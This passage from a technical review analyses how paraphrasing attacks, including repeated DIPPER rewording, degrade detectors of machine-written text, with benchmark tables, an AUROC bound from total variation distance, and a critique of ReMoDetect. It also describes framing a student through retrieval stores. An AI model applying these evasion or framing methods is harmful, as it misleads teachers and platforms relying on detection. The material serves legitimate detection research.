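A fourth dataset contained articles from ten fields, such as marketing and cybersecurity. On these, the larger detector caught 0.6% of the machine-written texts before any paraphrasing, despite an AUROC of 86%. Some of the human articles must have scored as very machine-like, which raised the threshold. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that trained detectors look robust on news partly because their training data included the human articles used in the test. They cite other work in which such detectors failed on unfamiliar human writing.

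### PADBen: rewording a person's text and rewording a machine's

All of these tests used paraphrased machine text. In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) call this attack plagiarism evasion and distinguish it from authorship obfuscation, where a machine paraphrases human text. They started with 16,233 human texts, most of them about a sentence long, each paired with a human paraphrase. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote machine counterparts by completing sentences. DIPPER, Gemini and Llama-3-8B paraphrased the human texts, and the machine texts went through one or three rounds of paraphrasing.

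The table gives AUROC in percent for single texts in balanced samples. RADAR is a trained classifier, although Zha and colleagues list it as zero-shot.

| Comparison | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | GLTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text / machine text | 78.9 | 67.2 | 58.3 | 48.0 |
| Human text / machine text reworded three times | 79.5 | 57.7 | 43.4 | 48.9 |
| Human text reworded by a person / by a machine | 64.4 | 58.1 | 44.3 | 46.1 |
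| Machine-reworded human text / machine-reworded machine text | 62.8 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 52.4 |

Three rounds of paraphrasing did not affect RADAR, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars lost 10 and 15 points. But a single sentence gives any detector little evidence, and at a 1% false positive rate RADAR caught only 6% of the machine texts, paraphrased or not. Of seven chat models prompted to act as detectors, the best reached 54% on unparaphrased single texts.

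Zha and colleagues conclude that detectors can handle plagiarism evasion but fail on authorship obfuscation. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because it comes mainly from the last row, where a machine has reworded both texts and a detector that flagged every text would also score 50%. None of their five tasks compares human originals with machine paraphrases of human text, which would test whether machine rewording makes a person's text look like AI output. The third row comes closest, and RADAR did somewhat better than chance on it.

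The distinction still matters to anyone who uses a detector. A school might let students use a program to polish their own drafts but forbid them to submit a chatbot's essay. A detector that responds mainly to the last program that processed the text can't enforce that rule.

### Training on paraphrases

RADAR's developers trained it alongside a paraphraser that was learning to evade it, so its training texts included many paraphrases of the kind an attacker would use. This seems to have worked against rewording, since RADAR lost less than four points to either attack in the RAID table and none in PADBen. ReMoDetect's developers also used rephrased text in training.

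However, the training did not protect RADAR against a change of genre. In the RAID tests it caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews. Its overall hit rate on unattacked text was also nearly nine percentage points below that of Binoculars, which needs no training. And because RADAR trained against a paraphraser its developers chose, they may have to retrain it when a new paraphraser comes out, as they would for a new generator.

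### Comparing style with known samples

In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) avoid training on text from the generators they want to catch. They trained a small model on Reddit comments by five million people. The model turns a handful of short texts into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the writing style. Training pulled together the vectors of texts one person wrote at different times and pushed apart those of different people. Because people write about many subjects over the years, the model has to rely on style more than topic.

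To use it as a detector, someone collects a few texts known to come from a model such as GPT-4 and computes a single vector for them. The detection score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector of the suspect texts. The team measured the area under the part of the curve below a 1% false-positive rate, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With ten texts of up to 128 tokens in each group, the style detector scored 0.96, log-rank 0.77 and OpenAI's trained detector 0.59.

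When the researchers reworded the suspect texts with DIPPER at its mildest setting, the style detector's performance fell as the share of reworded texts grew. Their remedy was to paraphrase the reference sample too. The detector then compares the suspect texts with both versions of the sample and counts the closer match, which made the fall smaller. (The comparison isn't a clean one, because the unprotected detector looked for one language model and the protected one for several.)

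The defence relies on the defender's paraphraser leaving traces similar to those of the attacker's paraphraser, and the test used only DIPPER. It also needs a sample from every language model of concern and several texts from the same suspect, so it suits a social media platform better than a teacher with one essay.

### Looking up stored outputs

Retrieval uses no statistical trace of machine writing at all. In the version that Krishna and colleagues propose, a company that runs a language model stores each output $y_i$ as a vector $f(y_i)$ that represents its content. When someone submits a text $y$ for checking, the program computes

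$$s(y)=\max_i \frac{f(y)\cdot f(y_i)}{\lVert f(y)\rVert\,\lVert f(y_i)\rVert}$$

which is the cosine similarity between the text and its closest match in the store. An unaltered output scores 1. A paraphrase scores a little less, and a threshold decides how much less still counts as a match.

The method resists rewording by design because it compares meaning, which a successful paraphrase has to keep. However human the text sounds, an attacker can lower the score only by changing the content they wanted.

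The researchers also tried BM25, a standard search method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones, and it worked better than the meaning vectors. On GPT-3.5 answers that DIPPER had reworded at its strongest setting, BM25 detected 96.2% at a 1% false positive rate, while the vectors detected 85.1%. Word matching probably works so well because even a heavy paraphrase has to keep most names, dates and technical terms.

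A store of a few thousand texts is an easy test, so a larger test used 15 million. BM25 caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% in the style of Wikipedia, down from 90.0% for Wikipedia with a store of one million. A larger store contains more texts that resemble human writing by chance, so the threshold has to rise. BM25 also did poorly on short texts. It caught fewer than a quarter of 20-token passages and needed about 50 tokens to work well.

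Computing costs are modest. In 2023 the researchers estimated that storing ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes a month. The larger demands are institutional:

- Every company whose model people might use has to keep a store and answer queries about it. Nobody can do this for an open model that runs on the attacker's own computer.
- The store holds users' conversations, and each answer to a query leaks a little about what is in it.

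Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a malicious teacher could also frame a student by asking the chatbot to paraphrase the student's own essay. The company would store the paraphrase, and a later check would match the student's original to it. This worked every time in their test.

### Paraphrasing several times

Sadasivan and colleagues also attacked retrieval by running texts through DIPPER repeatedly. The retrieval detector still caught almost all of the texts after one round, but less than 60% after five. A watermark detector's detection rate fell from 99.8% to 80.7% after one round and to below 20% after five.

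For detectors that use only the text, most of the drop in detection came in the first round of paraphrasing. The next table gives hit rates at a 1% false positive rate on news written by Llama-2-13B, with the smaller Llama-2-7B as the paraphraser. MAGE is a classifier trained on the output of many language models.

| Detector | Original | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.2 | 65.2 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
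| Log-rank | 98.0 | 56.4 | 44.4 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 67.2 | 40.4 | 31.6 | 30.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 64.8 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 52.4 |
| MAGE | 45.7 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 42.1 |

This pattern makes sense if a paraphraser mainly replaces the generator's style with its own. Most of that change would happen in the first round, and later rounds would only swap some of the paraphraser's phrases for others. Retrieval behaves differently because it depends on content, and a little content is lost in every round.

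Raters on a crowdsourcing site judged that 70% of DIPPER's first-round paraphrases kept all or nearly all of the meaning, compared with 61% in the fifth round. They also judged that 17.5% of the fifth-round paraphrases shared the original's topic but lost most of its information, a grade they gave to no first-round paraphrase. In one published example, Llama-2 reworded a report on Ireland's under-19 women's football team. By the third round, it had changed the team to Northern Ireland's and the wins over Bulgaria and Greece to wins over Spain and Scotland.

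The paraphrases did better in an automatic check, where a language model could still answer questions from them at least 95.5% of the time, compared with 97% for the originals. But this check was lenient, because the prompt gave the model the correct answer and asked whether the passage led to the same one. Some of the drop in retrieval's hit rate therefore comes from texts that are no longer paraphrases in the sense used here.

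### An upper limit on AUROC

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every detector, including ones nobody has built yet. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between machine and human text. Let *M* be the probability distribution of machine texts and *H* that of human texts. For any set *A* of possible texts, *M*(*A*) is the chance that a machine text falls in the set and *H*(*A*) the chance that a human text does. TV is the largest gap between the two that any set can produce:

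$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H)=\max_A |M(A)-H(A)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem is

$$\text{AUROC}\le \frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

The proof takes only a few lines. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts *A*. Its hit rate is *M*(*A*) and its false positive rate is *H*(*A*), so the hit rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. It also can't exceed 1. AUROC is the average hit rate over all false positive rates *x* from 0 to 1, so, writing *t* for TV,

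$$\text{AUROC}\le\int_0^{1-t}(x+t)\,dx+\int_{1-t}^{1}1\,dx=\frac{(1-t)^2}{2}+t(1-t)+t=\frac12+t-\frac{t^2}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.2, the first integral is 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.48 and the second is 0.2, which gives a ceiling of 0.68. The ceiling on the hit rate at 1% false positives is simply TV plus one point:

| TV | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible AUROC | 59.5% | 68% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
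| Highest possible hit rate at 1% false positives | 11% | 21% | 51% | 91% |

After a paraphrasing attack, the limit on detection depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human texts and reworded machine texts. A paraphraser that lowers this TV to 0.2 defeats every detector that uses only the text. But a paraphraser may replace one set of patterns that are unusual in human writing with another, as DIPPER seems to do, and then TV can stay the same or even rise.

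The theorem is sound, so the disagreement is about how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as language models improve. There are too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups. By this crude measure, larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human writing than smaller ones.

In RAID's results, however, training a model to chat made its writing easier to tell from a person's, even though it probably made the model more useful. The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is at least a detector's hit rate minus its false positive rate. At 5% false positives, Binoculars caught 91.7% of texts by the chat version of Mistral, so the TV for those texts was at least about 0.87. It caught 62.3% of texts by the base version, so the TV for those was at least about 0.57.

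Krishna and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't apply to retrieval, because retrieval's accuracy doesn't depend on how human the text sounds. The inequality does still hold. But once a company has stored its outputs, the detector only has to distinguish those stored texts from human writing, and people almost never write the same texts by chance. TV is then close to 1, so the theorem allows nearly perfect detection.

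### More text for each decision

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but reply that TV can be large for many texts together even when it is small for one. Suppose that 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts contain some habit, and that they differ in no other way. TV is then 0.2, and a detector given one text has an AUROC of only 60%. Given 25 independent texts from the same source, the detector can count how many contain the habit. The count averages 15 for a machine and 10 for a person, and the AUROC rises to about 93%, or 99.8% with 100 texts.

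In general, for *n* independent texts,

$$\mathrm{TV}_n = 1-e^{-nC+o(n)}$$

where *C* is a positive number (the Chernoff information) that depends on how much the two distributions differ, and *o*(*n*) stands for terms that grow more slowly than *n*. Unless the distributions are identical, TV approaches 1 as texts accumulate. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the distance for a single text means collecting four times as many.

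Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors rose from around 50% to around 90% as passages got longer. Paraphrasing with a T5 model lowered the larger detector's performance by about 15%, but it still rose with length. In another test, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. That gain is suspiciously large, because under the bell-curve model, two independent texts should raise the AUROC to only about 81%.

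Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the sentences of one document are not independent, and that a teacher can't ask a student for a dozen essays on the same assignment. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues allows for dependence but requires more text. The two sides are mostly describing different situations. A platform with 200 posts from a suspected bot can use the extra evidence, but a teacher with one essay is limited by the total variation distance (TV) for single essays, which already reflects the essay's length.

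### The limit applied to a reward score

A reward score is a number computed from a text, so the theorem covers it like any other detector. Reducing a text to one number can't add information, so the total variation distance between the reward distributions of reworded machine texts and human texts can't be larger than the distance between the distributions of the texts themselves.

A reward score therefore can't keep working as a detector against a paraphraser whose output is close to human writing. If the total variation distance between the reworded AI text and human text is 0.2, the detector's AUROC is at most 68%. If its AUROC was 95% on the original text, rewording must have changed its scores, whatever the theory about people's preferences predicts.

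By the same reasoning, if a reward detector catches 70% of reworded texts at a 1% false positive rate, the total variation distance (TV) between those texts and human writing is at least 0.69, so a large difference remains after paraphrasing. To remove it, an attacker would also have to bring the rewards into the human range. If machine texts score higher because people like them better, that means making the texts less appealing.

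## Three meanings of an insensitive score

People who call a score insensitive to rewording may be making any of three claims:

- The score is stable. A paraphrase gets nearly the same number as its original, so the score shift is close to zero for every text.
- The order is stable. If text A scores higher than text B, a paraphrase of A also scores higher than a paraphrase of B.
- The accuracy is stable. After someone rewords the machine texts, the detector still tells them from human ones.

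Lee and colleagues' argument is about the score itself, but experiments on detectors nearly always measure accuracy, and tests of reward models often measure the order of scores. A score can move a lot without reducing accuracy or changing the order. A score that stays the same under any faithful rewording should also withstand next year's paraphraser, whereas a detector that stayed accurate in one test may just have had a wide margin.

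(A score can also be perfectly stable and useless. A program that gives every text a 5 has a score shift of zero and an AUROC of 50%.)

### Stable order, moving scores

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the same question 4 and 1, then scores them −1 and −4 after someone rewords both. Each score has fallen by 5, but the order and the difference of 3 are unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry formula still predicts that 95% of people would choose the higher-scoring answer. In a paraphrasing attack, however, only the machine's answer changes. If the machine wrote the answer that first scored 4, that answer now scores −1 while the human answer still scores 1, and the detector ranks the two in the wrong order.

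Shill and Nandi found nearly this pattern in real texts. Synonym swaps lowered the log-likelihood scores of machine texts by 93% of the original gap between machine and human texts, and lowered the scores of human texts by 77% of that gap. The AUROC was 75% for the original texts, 73% when both machine and human texts were reworded, and 51% when only the machine texts were.

The order in which a reward model ranks responses is still worth measuring. Putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a lower reward could be correct. If both responses get quotation marks, their order should not change. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) mostly measured order in *reWordBench* for this reason, and they note that some alterations barely affected it while changing the rewards drastically.

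### Stable accuracy, moving scores

Suppose a detector gives five machine texts scores of 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and gives their paraphrases 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 respectively. Only one text keeps its score, and two move by 6 points. But the paraphrases have the same five scores as the originals, in a different order, so the detector's AUROC and its hit rate at every threshold are unchanged.

Rewording can also change scores in a way that helps the detector. On a second collection of texts, Shill and Nandi found that back-translating only the AI-written texts raised the AUROC of RADAR, the classifier trained against a paraphraser, from 92.1% to 95.6%. When the human texts were back-translated too, the AUROC was 55.4%, and a threshold set to flag 1% of the original human texts flagged 37% of their back-translated versions. RADAR's score was therefore highly sensitive to back-translation, although a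 test that changed only the AI-written texts would have made it look robust.

### A wide gap can hide a large shift

Even when rewording lowers every machine score by the same amount, accuracy can stay high if the gap between machine and human scores was wide to begin with, as the bell-curve model used earlier for word-probability scores shows. If the human mean is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the machine mean equals the separation *d*. AUROC depends on the difference between a random machine score and a random human score, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the model's formula for AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2).

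Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, call this equal-variance model perhaps the most common one for such data. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of human texts.

Suppose one detector has a separation of 3, and rewording lowers all its machine scores by 1. Another has a separation of 1, and rewording lowers all its machine scores by 0.3.

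| | Separation 3, shift of −1 | Separation 1, shift of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98.3% → 92.1% | 76.0% → 69.0% |
| Hit rate at 1% false positives | 75% → 37% | 9% → 5% |
| Fall in AUROC as a share of its starting value | 6% | 9% |
| The same, after subtracting 50 points from each AUROC | 13% | 27% |
| Loss of separation | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The score of the detector with the wide gap moved more than three times as far, yet its AUROC fell slightly less. AUROC changes only when a pair of texts changes order, and a downward shift of 1 reverses only those pairs in which the machine text scored higher by less than 1. About 6% of pairs are that close when the average lead is 3. With an average lead of 1, a shift of just 0.3 reverses about 7% of pairs.

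The hit rate reacts differently because it depends on how many machine texts score just above the threshold. The threshold of 2.33 is close to the machine mean of 3, where machine scores are most concentrated. About 38% of machine texts score between 2.33 and 3.33, and a shift of −1 moves all of them below the threshold. The detector then catches little more than a third of the machine texts instead of three quarters, while its AUROC still looks excellent.

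*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a compromise, a weighted AUROC in which the weight halves with every five-point rise in the false positive rate. This emphasises the thresholds people might really use. However, it still measures accuracy and doesn't show how far the score moved.

### Why percentage falls in AUROC mislead

Lee and colleagues measure the effect of rewording as the percentage fall in AUROC, and cite the small falls for reward-based detectors to support their claim about the score. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) uses the same measure, which it calls the "AUROC Drop Ratio", and recommends it as a fair way to compare detectors with different original AUROCs.

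Comparing detectors by their percentage fall in AUROC isn't fair, because a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%, not zero. A detector that falls from 60% to 50% has lost all its ability to detect AI-written text, but its percentage fall is only 17%. A detector that starts at 98.3% and has the same percentage fall ends at about 82%, which is still far better than guessing.

Subtracting 50 points from each AUROC before calculating the percentage loss would fix this, since the fall from 60% to 50% would then count as a loss of 100%. (Doubling the result gives a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, which Irwin and Hautus connect to the Gini coefficient used to measure inequality.) But the correction doesn't help when AUROC is near its maximum, where large shifts in a detector's score barely change it. By the corrected measure, the detector in the table whose score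 moved by 0.3 looks twice as badly affected as the one whose score moved by 1.

### Loss of separation

A better measure is the loss of separation, which is the separation before rewording minus the separation after it. If a paper gives only AUROCs or hit rates, readers can run the model backwards:

$$d=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\qquad\text{or}\qquad d=2.33+\Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate at 1\%})$$

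where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. AUROCs of 98.3% and 92.1% give separations of 3 and 2, so the loss is 1. Since the attacker leaves the human texts alone, the loss of separation in this model is the average score shift with its sign reversed, in standard deviations. It is therefore possible to estimate from published accuracy figures how far a score moved on average.

*ARB* includes a test in which the language model that wrote a text also rewrites it. The hit rate at 1% false positives fell from 91.2% to 78.3% for Fast-DetectGPT and from 93.5% to 83.0% for Binoculars. These falls of 13 and 10.5 points each correspond to a loss of separation of just under 0.6, which in the statistical model would have lowered either detector's AUROC by less than one point.

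The conversion from AUROC becomes unreliable near 100%. An AUROC of 99.8% converts to a separation of 4.1 and one of 99.9% to 4.4, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise of a small test, changes the estimated separation by 0.3. An AUROC of 100% can't be converted at all. When the scores are available, it is better to calculate the separation directly from them.

Whether a reward score seems stable can also depend on whether its shift is measured in standard deviations or in another unit. Suppose human rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and machine rewards average 1.5 points higher, a separation of three standard deviations. Rewording then lowers every machine reward by 0.5 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 38% of people would still choose the paraphrase over the original, so the predicted preference has changed only modestly. For detection, the size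 of the shift depends on how widely human scores are spread. Here it is a full standard deviation, and the hit rate falls from 75% to 37%. Lee and colleagues' premise that people like both versions about equally could therefore be roughly true even when the detector fails.

### Where the model fails

The equal-variance model's predictions are sometimes close to measured results. From the AUROCs that Lee and colleagues report on GPT-4 texts, it predicts hit rates of 12% for a base reward model and 71% for ReMoDetect, and they measured 17% and 77%. It is less accurate on their results for log-likelihood, which had an AUROC of 85.5% on stories and 79.8% on news. From these, it predicts a higher hit rate on stories (20%) than on news (13%), but the measured rate was lower on stories (9%) than on news (24%).

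One possible cause of such failures is that machine and human scores have different spreads. Lee and colleagues saw this in ReMoDetect, where training bunched the machine scores together and spread the human ones out. If machine scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, while human scores keep a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formulas become

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),\qquad \text{hit rate at 1\%}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-2.33}{\sigma}\right)$$

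*Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the first, and the second follows from a general formula in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*. Suppose a paraphraser leaves the mean score of machine text at 2 but halves the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. The AUROC rises from 92% to 96%, while the hit rate falls from 37% to 26%. The average score shift is zero because high scores fall and low scores rise. Such narrowing would explain why DIPPER moved the AUROC and the hit rate in opposite directions for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT in Shill and Nandi's tests.

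In this example, the original texts are easier to catch at false positive rates below 2.3%, and the paraphrases are easier to catch above that. If hit rate were plotted against false positive rate, the two curves would cross. Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025), in *Ready to ROC?*, advise researchers to look at the curves before comparing AUROCs, and to compare only the relevant part of the area under them if they overlap.

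Skewed scores can lower the hit rate even more. Suppose 98% of human texts follow the usual bell curve around 0, but the other 2% have scores centred on 5, perhaps because they are written in an encyclopedic style. Machine texts have a mean score of 3. To flag only 1% of human texts, the threshold must be 5, which gives a hit rate of about 2%. The AUROC is still 96%, which the equal-variance formulas would convert into a hit rate of 59%.

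The model also assumes that rewording moves every machine score by the same amount. If the shifts instead average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and are unrelated to the original scores, some paraphrases gain and others lose. With a machine mean of 3, the AUROC then falls from 98.3% to 95.8% and the hit rate from 75% to 68%. The two means are as far apart as before, so a separation calculated from the means shows no loss, while one calculated from the AUROC shows a loss of about 0.6. The average size of a shift, up or down, is 0.8 standard deviations, but researchers can measure this only by comparing each paraphrase with its own original.

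## The argument that a reward score survives rewording

Lee and colleagues presented ReMoDetect at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024. Its main finding is that reward models score text from chat models higher than human writing. The team suggests that this score also withstands rewording in only a few sentences of an appendix, while trying to explain a table of test results.

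### Machine texts get higher rewards

The base reward model in most of the tests was OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, a free model with 435 million parameters. Its developers did not train it to recognise who or what wrote an answer. It still separated GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 92.8%. On the same stories, log-likelihood reached 85.5%, DetectGPT 80.9% and Fast-DetectGPT 96.1%.

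The base reward model did better on stories than on news and answers to biomedical questions combined. Its AUROC averaged 79.0% across all three, which implies an average of about 72% on the latter two. Lee and colleagues suggest that rewards separate human from machine-written biomedical texts less well because developers align chat models more on everyday writing than on expert material. Three other reward models, with 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters, also scored machine-written stories higher than human ones. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma model separated the two groups better than the 2-billion-parameter version.

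The team compares this to a Go program that trains only to win and ends up beating human experts. The comparison is loose because winning is the real objective in Go, whereas a reward is an estimate of what people like. A language model can learn to raise that estimate without writing anything people like more.

### How ReMoDetect changes the reward model

ReMoDetect is the OpenAssistant model, trained further to widen the gap between machine and human scores. The training data is HC3, a collection of questions with answers from both people and ChatGPT. The training again uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but now treats ChatGPT's answer as the preferred one.

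A detector trained on one chat model's answers could learn little beyond that model's writing patterns. To limit this, the team used replay, in which the detector also rescored examples from its original preference data during training and received a penalty for departing from its old scores.

The team also made a third kind of text. They gave Llama-3-70B the human answers as numbered sentences and asked it to paraphrase a randomly chosen half of them. The training ranks the pure machine text highest, the half-rephrased human text in the middle, and the untouched human text lowest. With *M*, *X* and *H* for these three kinds of text, the quantity that training minimises is

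$$\ell(M,H)+0.3\,\ell(X,H)+0.3\,\ell(M,X)+0.01\,\lVert r(Z)-r_0(Z)\rVert$$

$$\ell(a,b)=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

The penalty ℓ(*a*, *b*) is small when *a* has a much higher reward than *b*. It is 0.31 when *a*'s reward is one point higher and 1.31 when it is one point lower. The last term is replay, where *Z* is the old examples, *r* is the current rewards and *r*₀ is the rewards before the new training.

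The table gives results on GPT-4's texts, in percent, as the team added each part of the training.

| Training | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None (base reward model) | 79.0 | 16.7 |
| Machine ranked above human | 90.5 | 38.9 |
| Replay added | 95.5 | 59.3 |
| Half-rephrased texts added | 97.9 | 77.0 |

The detector also works on text from chat models that were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 99.5% on stories by Claude 3 Opus. ChatGPT-Detector, a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same HC3 answers, had an AUROC of 24.1%, so it usually rated the human stories as more machine-like than Claude's.

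After this training, the score no longer estimates how much people like a text. A person and GPT-4 Turbo each wrote a story about a teenager who can see how dangerous people are. The human story scored −6.01, and the machine story, which ends with a lesson about people being complex, scored 4.91. If the scores were still Bradley-Terry rewards, this gap would mean that only about two readers in 100,000 would choose the human story. In another pair, Claude 3 Opus's version of a news report scored 4.04 even though its first sentence is garbled, while the original scored −1.70.

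The detector does not seem to need a target that was trained on preferences, either. Its average AUROC was 97.1% on texts by a version of OLMo, an open model, whose name marks it as having had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. (Those examples may themselves have come from a model trained on preferences, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.)

### The T5 rephrasing tests

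For the attack, the team reworded the sentences of each machine-written text with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model. The test covered six generators and the same three kinds of writing: stories, news and biomedical answers. The results include the base reward model for three of the generators. The figures are AUROC in percent, before and after rewording.

| Generator | Base reward model | ReMoDetect | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-likelihood |
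|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 → 71.2 | 97.9 → 87.2 | 90.6 → 74.5 | 82.1 → 63.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.9 → 71.0 | 98.5 → 88.3 | 96.8 → 87.9 | 93.5 → 79.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 64.1 → 55.8 | 81.8 → 67.4 | 79.9 → 64.5 | 79.2 → 64.9 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the base reward model and ReMoDetect had the two smallest percentage falls. This is true for Gemini Pro and for GPT-4, where the base reward model fell by 9.9%, ReMoDetect by 10.9% and Fast-DetectGPT by 17.7%. But for Llama-3-70B, Fast-DetectGPT fell by 9.2%, less than ReMoDetect (10.4%) or the base reward model (12.3%).

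Percentage falls in AUROC are a poor measure in any case. Under the equal-variance bell-curve model, the same results correspond to these separations:

| Generator | Base reward model | ReMoDetect | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.14 → 0.79 | 2.88 → 1.61 | 1.86 → 0.93 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.24 → 0.78 | 3.07 → 1.68 | 2.62 → 1.65 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.51 → 0.21 | 1.28 → 0.64 | 1.19 → 0.53 |

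The base reward model lost the least on texts from all three generators, between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, while Fast-DetectGPT lost between 0.7 and 1.0. This is the paper's best evidence that reward scores survive rewording. However, ReMoDetect lost more than Fast-DetectGPT on texts from GPT-4 (1.27 against 0.93) and Llama (1.39 against 0.96), and about the same on Gemini Pro's.

By this estimate, ReMoDetect's scores also moved further than Fast-DetectGPT's on the other three generators. ReMoDetect lost 1.22 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.97 on GPT-4 Turbo and 1.20 on Claude 3 Opus, while Fast-DetectGPT lost 0.89, 0.74 and 0.77. On GPT-4 Turbo, ReMoDetect's scores moved about 30% further, even though its fall from 98.9% to 94.6% was about half of Fast-DetectGPT's in percentage terms.

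These conversions are rough because each AUROC is an average over three kinds of writing and because the bell-curve model won't fit all of them. The averaging has little effect on the starting values, though. Converting ReMoDetect's GPT-4 results separately for each kind of writing and then averaging gives 2.94 instead of 2.88.

ReMoDetect started with a lead over Fast-DetectGPT and kept it after rewording, though the lead nearly vanished on Llama's texts. For the reworded GPT-4 texts, the bell-curve model predicts that ReMoDetect would catch about 24% at a 1% false positive rate, and Fast-DetectGPT about 8%.

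### The argument in four premises

In their appendix, Lee and colleagues write that people's preference for a text "doesn't change much" when someone paraphrases a few words, and that the reward score is therefore independent of minor variations in a sentence. They call this a hypothesis, and say that their results support it. Spelled out, the argument needs four steps:

1. Rewording barely changes how much people like a text.
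2. The reward model's score tracks how much people like a text.
3. So rewording barely changes the score.
4. The gap between machine and human scores is larger than the change, so the detector still works.

The team states the first and third steps. The purpose of a reward model implies the second, and the fourth connects a stable score to an accurate detector.

Step 3 doesn't follow if "tracks" only means that the score goes up and down with liking in general. Write the reward as *r* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is how much people like the text and *e* is the reward model's error. When someone rewords the text, the score shift is

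$$\Delta r=\Delta q+\Delta e$$

If people like both versions equally, Δ*q* is zero and the whole shift is a change in the error. Suppose *q* has a standard deviation of 3 points across different answers, and each text has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The reward then has a correlation of 0.95 with liking, which would be excellent. But the shift is the difference between two independent errors, so its standard deviation is 1.4 points. With a 1.4-point shift, the reward model predicts that 80% of people would prefer one version, when they have no preference.

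The argument therefore needs a reward model whose errors stay the same when the wording changes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models kept their preferences between answers after a chat model had reworded every answer, though this is evidence about how the answers rank, not about their scores. There is some reason to doubt that the base reward model here meets the requirement. It picked the preferred answer in 62% to 71% of comparisons on three of its test sets, and in 99.88% on a fourth, which was synthetic. OpenAssistant suspects that the preferred answers in the synthetic set share some surface pattern, and a model that relies on such a pattern may change its score when a paraphraser removes the pattern. Lee and colleagues included that synthetic set in their replay data, so their training may have helped to preserve any such reliance.

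The second step is false for ReMoDetect, which was deliberately trained to score text by whether a machine wrote it instead of whether people prefer it. The argument properly applies only to the base reward model.

The fourth step is also too weak. The base reward model meets its condition on GPT-4's texts, where the gap of 1.14 standard deviations is larger than the movement of 0.35, but it caught only 17% of those texts at 1% false positives even before rewording. In the bell-curve model, catching half of the reworded texts at that threshold requires a remaining separation of 2.33 standard deviations. Neither reward score reached this on any of the six generators, though ReMoDetect came close on GPT-4 Turbo, with 2.27.

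### A sum over tokens and one number for the whole text

One reason to expect a reward score to be steadier than log-likelihood is that log-likelihood has a separate term for each token, so nothing else in the text can make up for an unlikely synonym.

A reward model first turns the whole text, along with the prompt, into a list of numbers, its hidden representation *h*. The last layer then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

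$$r=\sum_k u_k h_k$$

Rewording changes the score much only if it changes numbers that have large weights. Suppose one number in *h* reflects how well the text answers the question and another reflects how formal it is, and a paraphrase lowers the formality number from 5 to 1 without changing the other. The reward falls by 0.4 if formality has a weight of 0.1, and by 4 if the weight is 1. Training sets the weights, and formality will get a substantial weight if the people who supplied the comparisons usually preferred formal answers.

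Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how much this design matters. They compared ordinary reward models with implicit rewards, which are calculated from token probabilities:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *π* is the trained language model, *π*ref is the model it started from, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, and β is a constant. The two reward models in each pair started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons with the same formula, so they differed only in how they computed the reward.

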